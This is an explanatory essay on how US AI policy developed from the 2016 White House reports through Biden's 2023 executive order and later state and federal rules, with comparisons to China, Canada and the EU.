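The State Council's own text is the most direct available evidence of the drafters' thinking. It cites the efforts of "the world's major developed countries" to issue AI plans and strategies as a reason for China to treat AI as a matter of national strategy. The passage names no country, but the drafters were very likely thinking of the United States, which had published three reports on AI within the previous year.

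The White House reports probably helped prompt China's 2017 plan, and they may explain why Chinese leaders wanted a more ambitious plan than the three-year one they already had. The evidence that China used them as a model is much weaker. Given AlphaGo and the earlier industrial programs, China would probably have produced a large AI plan anyway, perhaps somewhat later.

### Canada, and the dispute over who was first

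Canada is often credited with the first national AI strategy. Stanford's AI Index (2021), an annual survey of the field, dates it to 2017 and counts more than 30 similar documents from other countries and regions by December 2020.

Whether Canada was first depends on what counts as a strategy. Agrawal, Goldfarb and their fellow economist Joshua Gans had already called the October 2016 reports a "comprehensive national plan for AI". If national goals and priorities are enough, the United States was ahead of Canada, but China's three-year plan of May 2016 has a good claim to being first. If a strategy also needs a budget, the American reports don't qualify. People who call Canada first are presumably using a stricter definition or treating the American documents as advice.

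The three economists wrote their article to draw lessons for other governments "such as Canada", and a version appeared in *Harvard Business Review* on December 21, 2016. Canada's strategy followed in 2017, so the American reports could have influenced it. The article also shows that people interested in Canadian policy were reading them closely.

But the economists didn't simply advise Canada to do the same. They did admire parts of the American approach, including its plans for education and for the use of AI in public services, and they thought every country should follow the advice to monitor AI progress abroad. Elsewhere they saw openings for rivals:

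- **Research.** The Americans hadn't decided which research most needed public money. Canada had become a leader in deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, while such questions were still open. Other countries could do likewise by backing promising researchers with unusual approaches.
- **Talent.** The United States wanted a larger AI workforce and would probably recruit abroad, so countries with strong computer science departments should prepare to defend them.
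- **Regulation.** A country could attract carmakers and related businesses by being early with rules that favored self-driving cars, even if it did little AI research itself.
- **General AI.** Since the Americans weren't making policy for general AI, another country could attract investment by planning for its early arrival.

A Canadian government that took all this advice would have deliberately adopted a different strategy from the American one. The article shows only what three economists recommended. It doesn't show that the people who drafted Canada's strategy read it, or that they used the White House reports themselves.

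### Later strategies

For later strategies, similarity to the American reports is weaker evidence of influence, because by 2018 a drafter could have taken the ideas of supporting AI research and retraining workers from Canada, China or several other places.

According to Roberts and colleagues, the European Commission set three priorities for AI in 2018: increasing technological and industrial capacity, preparing for economic and social change through education and social protection, and creating a suitable legal and ethical framework. The first two are very close to the advice in the White House jobs report. But the European Parliament's committee had called for research money, digital skills and monitoring of job trends in May 2016, before the White House published any of its reports, so the Commission could have arrived at those two priorities without them.

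European officials moved closer to the American view of what AI is. The 2016 draft had treated it mainly as a component of robots, but later European policy also covered standalone software. On the third priority, though, they moved much further from the American reliance on existing rules. In 2021 the Commission proposed an AI Act that would ban some uses, impose duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems, and allow fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €30 million.

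## What did US policy keep and change between 2017 and the 2023 executive order?

Between 2017 and 2023, US policy kept the 2016 research agenda almost intact. For most of that time, it also continued to favor existing rules over new ones. The largest change came in October 2023, when President Joe Biden ordered AI companies to give the government information that the Obama White House had only asked them to share voluntarily.

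### A slow start under Trump

The Trump administration did little with the reports at first. In February 2018, seven months after China published its national plan, Metz reported that AI experts in industry and universities saw almost no follow-up from the White House. Tim Hwang, who had worked on AI policy at Google, said they were "still waiting on the White House to provide some direction".

Part of the problem was staffing. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had overseen the 2016 reports, had no director and four empty assistant posts. Michael Kratsios, the deputy chief technology officer, was running it. He had been chief of staff at an investment fund run by Peter Thiel, a supporter of Trump's campaign. Kratsios told Metz that the concerns were unfounded.

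The pace picked up within months. In May 2018 the office brought more than 100 officials, researchers and executives to a White House summit on AI in industry, and in August the administration ordered a revision of the research plan. On February 11, 2019, Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative. As the National Science and Technology Council described it, the order told agencies to:

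- give AI research priority in their budgets
- widen access to data and computing resources
- help the country lead in technical standards
- offer education and training for work with AI

All four subjects had appeared in the October 2016 reports, but the recommendations in those reports did not bind federal agencies, as an executive order does. DeFranco and Biersmith (2024), in *Assessing the State of AI Policy*, also credit the order with prompting the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. Biden later named this framework among the steps his own order built on.

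### Seven strategies, then eight, then nine

The Trump administration updated the research plan in June 2019. It kept all seven strategies and added an eighth, on partnerships between the federal government and universities, companies and allied countries. The National Science and Technology Council called the 2016 plan "prescient" and pointed out that governments around the world had since issued their own versions.

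The council had also acted on the 2016 plan's advice that agencies coordinate their AI research. It set up a three-level structure, with agency heads at the top, a planning group below them and a group of technical experts below that. The council explicitly presented this structure as a way to carry out the 2016 recommendation, which is unusually good evidence of the plan's influence.

Congress made the arrangement more durable with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, as part of the annual defense bill. Brookings' *What does the 2024 election mean for the future of AI governance* describes the act as codifying Trump's 2019 initiative. A president could have quietly let the 2016 arrangements lapse, but the act wrote federal coordination and research planning into a statute that only Congress can repeal. It also created an advisory committee, which began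 work in April 2022.

The Biden administration's May 2023 update reaffirmed the eight strategies and added a ninth, on international collaboration in research. The Obama White House had already favored both this idea and the earlier addition, working with industry. Recommendations 20 and 21 of its 2016 policy report called for engagement and research exchange with other countries.

The plan's emphasis changed more than its list of strategies did. In 2019 Kratsios introduced the plan as a way to help the United States keep its lead. In 2023 the National Science and Technology Council wrote that to gain the benefits of AI, the country "must first work to manage its risks." It also changed the first strategy from long-term investment in AI research to long-term investment in "fundamental and responsible" research.

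The strategies probably lasted partly because they were broad enough for agencies to fit almost any AI project under one of them. NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* uses the 2016 strategies to classify federal research, but it doesn't show that they led any agency to fund different research.

### Did Obama and Trump share one approach?

Adam Thierer, then a researcher at the free-market Mercatus Center, thought the continuity went well beyond research. He argued that Obama and Trump shared a "light-touch" approach that dated back to the Clinton administration's internet policy (Thierer, 2020). In 1997 Clinton's officials declared that the private sector should lead and that the internet should not be a regulated industry. Thierer saw the same attitude in Obama, who told *Wired* in 2016 that early in a technology's life "a thousand flowers should bloom".

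Thierer's main evidence is that both administrations relied on "soft law", such as guidance, workshops and voluntary standards that no court enforces. The best example is the guidance on self-driving cars that Obama's transportation department issued in 2016. Trump's department kept revising it, reaching version 4.0 in January 2020. Thierer wrote that these documents read like friendly advice. VentureBeat's *Obama-era tech advisors list potential challenges for the White House’s AI principles* reports that some of the staff also stayed the same.

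As Thierer says, neither Obama nor Trump imposed broad rules on AI. But this is weaker evidence of a shared philosophy than it looks, because two governments can leave an industry alone for different reasons. Thierer also cites the 2019 research plan as a sign that Trump built on Obama's policy framework. The National Science and Technology Council deliberately kept regulation out of that plan, so it can show that the two administrations agreed on which research to fund, but not that they agreed on what to regulate.

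The Obama and Trump administrations seem to have disagreed about how much to regulate AI. In January 2020 the Trump White House published draft guidance telling agencies to "avoid regulatory or non-regulatory actions that needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". Former Obama advisers told VentureBeat that the principles were a good start in many ways, but that the simple instruction to avoid overregulating business was a mistake. Thierer conceded that Trump's team leaned further toward letting companies innovate without permission. Obama's transportation department had considered requiring approval for self-driving cars before they went on sale, though it took no formal action.

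In May 2019 the Federal Railroad Administration dropped an Obama-era proposal to require at least two crew members on trains. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, praised this as an example of light-touch regulation. This is a small case, but withdrawing an Obama-era proposal is weak evidence that Trump was continuing Obama's approach.

The two administrations also had different spending priorities. In 2020, the Trump administration proposed doubling federal research funding for AI and quantum computing while cutting the budgets of agencies including the National Science Foundation and NIST. The 2016 policy report had recommended more basic research in all areas. Thierer's comparison also leaves out the jobs report, in which Obama's economists called for wage insurance and a six-fold increase in training funding.

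The most important objection rests on a remark Thierer quotes, in which Obama told *Wired* that as technologies mature, "the government needs to be involved a little bit more". This suggests he meant his light touch for an early stage of the technology. On that reading, a later president could regulate AI more heavily and still be following Obama's approach, so it is hard to say whether Biden's order departed from the 2016 approach or extended it.

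Thierer no longer sees much of a common approach. In August 2026 he called the American system "very arbitrary ad hoc governance", according to the R Street Institute's *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI is still missing* (2026).

### Biden's order beside the 2016 reports

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It differs from the 2016 reports most clearly on four points.

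| | 2016 reports | 2023 order |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers | No new duties | Mandatory reports on powerful models and large computing clusters |
| Agencies' own use of AI | "Extra care" in decisions about people | Minimum safeguards for uses that affect rights or safety |
| Standards and testing | Research on standards, benchmarks and test environments | Deadlines for testing guidelines and tools |
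| Knowledge of frontier progress | Companies volunteer information | Companies must report training plans and test results |

Biden's method was closer to the 2016 approach than the table suggests. He could not create an AI regulator or pass an AI law by executive order, so he used existing agencies and statutes. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), commits the government to enforcing current consumer protection law against companies that use AI, an approach consistent with the 2016 policy report.

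But Biden was more willing to turn advice into rules. He had the Department of Homeland Security add the NIST risk framework to its safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Agencies then had 240 days to start making those guidelines mandatory, in whole or in part. He also told the commerce secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for hacking.

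The 2016 research plan called for benchmarks and shared test environments without specifying who should build them or when. In 2023, Biden gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for testing powerful models. He gave the Department of Energy the same deadline to plan tools for detecting whether a model could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. These tools had to work on systems somewhat more capable than those available at the time.

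The parties have differed least over agencies' own use of AI. Brookings' *Five points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* found that the first Trump administration, the Biden administration and the second Trump administration all accepted that the government needs rules for its own AI. A president can set such rules without Congress and without requiring anything of private companies, which may be why they last.

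### From a request to a legal duty

Reporting under the 2016 Recommendation 12 was voluntary, and companies that chose to report had to decide for themselves which milestones were worth reporting.

Section 4.2 of the Federal Register text gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a potential "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defense. A dual-use foundation model has all of these features:

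- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns from raw material such as text without people labeling it.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
- It works in a wide range of contexts.
- It is very good, or someone could easily make it very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health.

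The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still meets the definition if its developer has added safeguards against misuse. The third example made loss of control part of a legal definition, a departure from 2016, when the White House advised against letting fears of uncontrollable machines drive policy.

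Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so the order also set a simpler test based on the amount of computation used. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). Eight billion people each doing one calculation a second would need about 400 million years to do that many.

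The threshold measures the total amount of calculation, so a company can't avoid it by training more slowly on fewer computers. A separate rule covered the computers themselves. Anyone with a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center with fast connections, had to report its location and power. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of exactly that size would reach the model threshold in

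10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real training is less efficient, so it would take longer. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, presumably because a much smaller model could be dangerous if it specialized in biology.

Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses more of the models it should cover. It can also cover large models that are harmless. Biden's order partly addressed this by telling the commerce secretary to update the conditions regularly. The advantage of a threshold is that a company can estimate before training starts whether a model will exceed it, whereas nobody could estimate in advance whether a model would reach the 2016 milestones, such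 as housecleaning robots.

Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their current and planned training, who held the finished model's parameters, and how they protected both from theft or tampering. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to disclose any tests they had run on four subjects:

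- whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop, acquire or use
- whether it could discover software flaws and exploit them
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could copy or spread itself

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, told Reason that the reporting rule was typical of Biden's focus on AI's risks over its benefits. The rule was fairly modest, though. It made disclosure compulsory, but companies needed no permission to train or release a model, and before NIST issued its guidance they had to report only the red-team tests they had chosen to run.

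### Why the policy changed

The 2016 reports probably had little direct influence on the reporting rule. Biden opened the order by saying that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead". In a passage on civil rights, he said his administration would build on the NIST framework, his 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and an earlier order on racial equity, but he named nothing from 2016.

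Newer events better explain the timing of the 2023 order. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eleven months before the order, and showed millions of people that one system could write essays, computer code and much else. Biden's order deals at length with this kind of AI, which had few commercial uses when the Obama White House wrote its 2016 reports.

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. They agreed to red-team their models for biological risks, hacking ability, the effects of using tools and the ability to self-replicate. Three months later, the reporting rule in Biden's executive order demanded test results on the same four subjects. A match on such a specific list is good evidence that his officials started from the commitments. None of the 23 recommendations of 2016 contains anything like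 this list.

This is an inference from dates and wording. Testimony from the people who drafted the order would be better evidence, and it might reveal an influence from the 2016 reports that the text doesn't show. The reports could also have mattered indirectly, since they helped create the habit of coordination that later AI policy relied on. But even without them, the government would have had ample reason to write the same rule in 2023.

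### What is left of it

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, on the grounds that it was excessively regulatory, according to the Cato Institute. Three days later he ordered a review of everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). The 2023 research plan has fared better, if only by default. In spring 2025 the government asked how to rewrite it to make the United States the "unrivaled world leader" in AI, and NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) lists 332 responses, but the new version doesn't seem to have appeared. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the Office of Science and Technology Policy still owed an AI plan, probably this one.

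As of December 2026, federal reporting is voluntary again, and the binding rules come from the states. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to models with advanced hacking abilities and does not authorize mandatory licensing. In September, six companies signed a White House accord on audits and internal controls, which Duball described as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By contrast, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days since January 2026, and New York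 will require incident reports within 72 hours from January 2027 (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). California's law also uses Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations.
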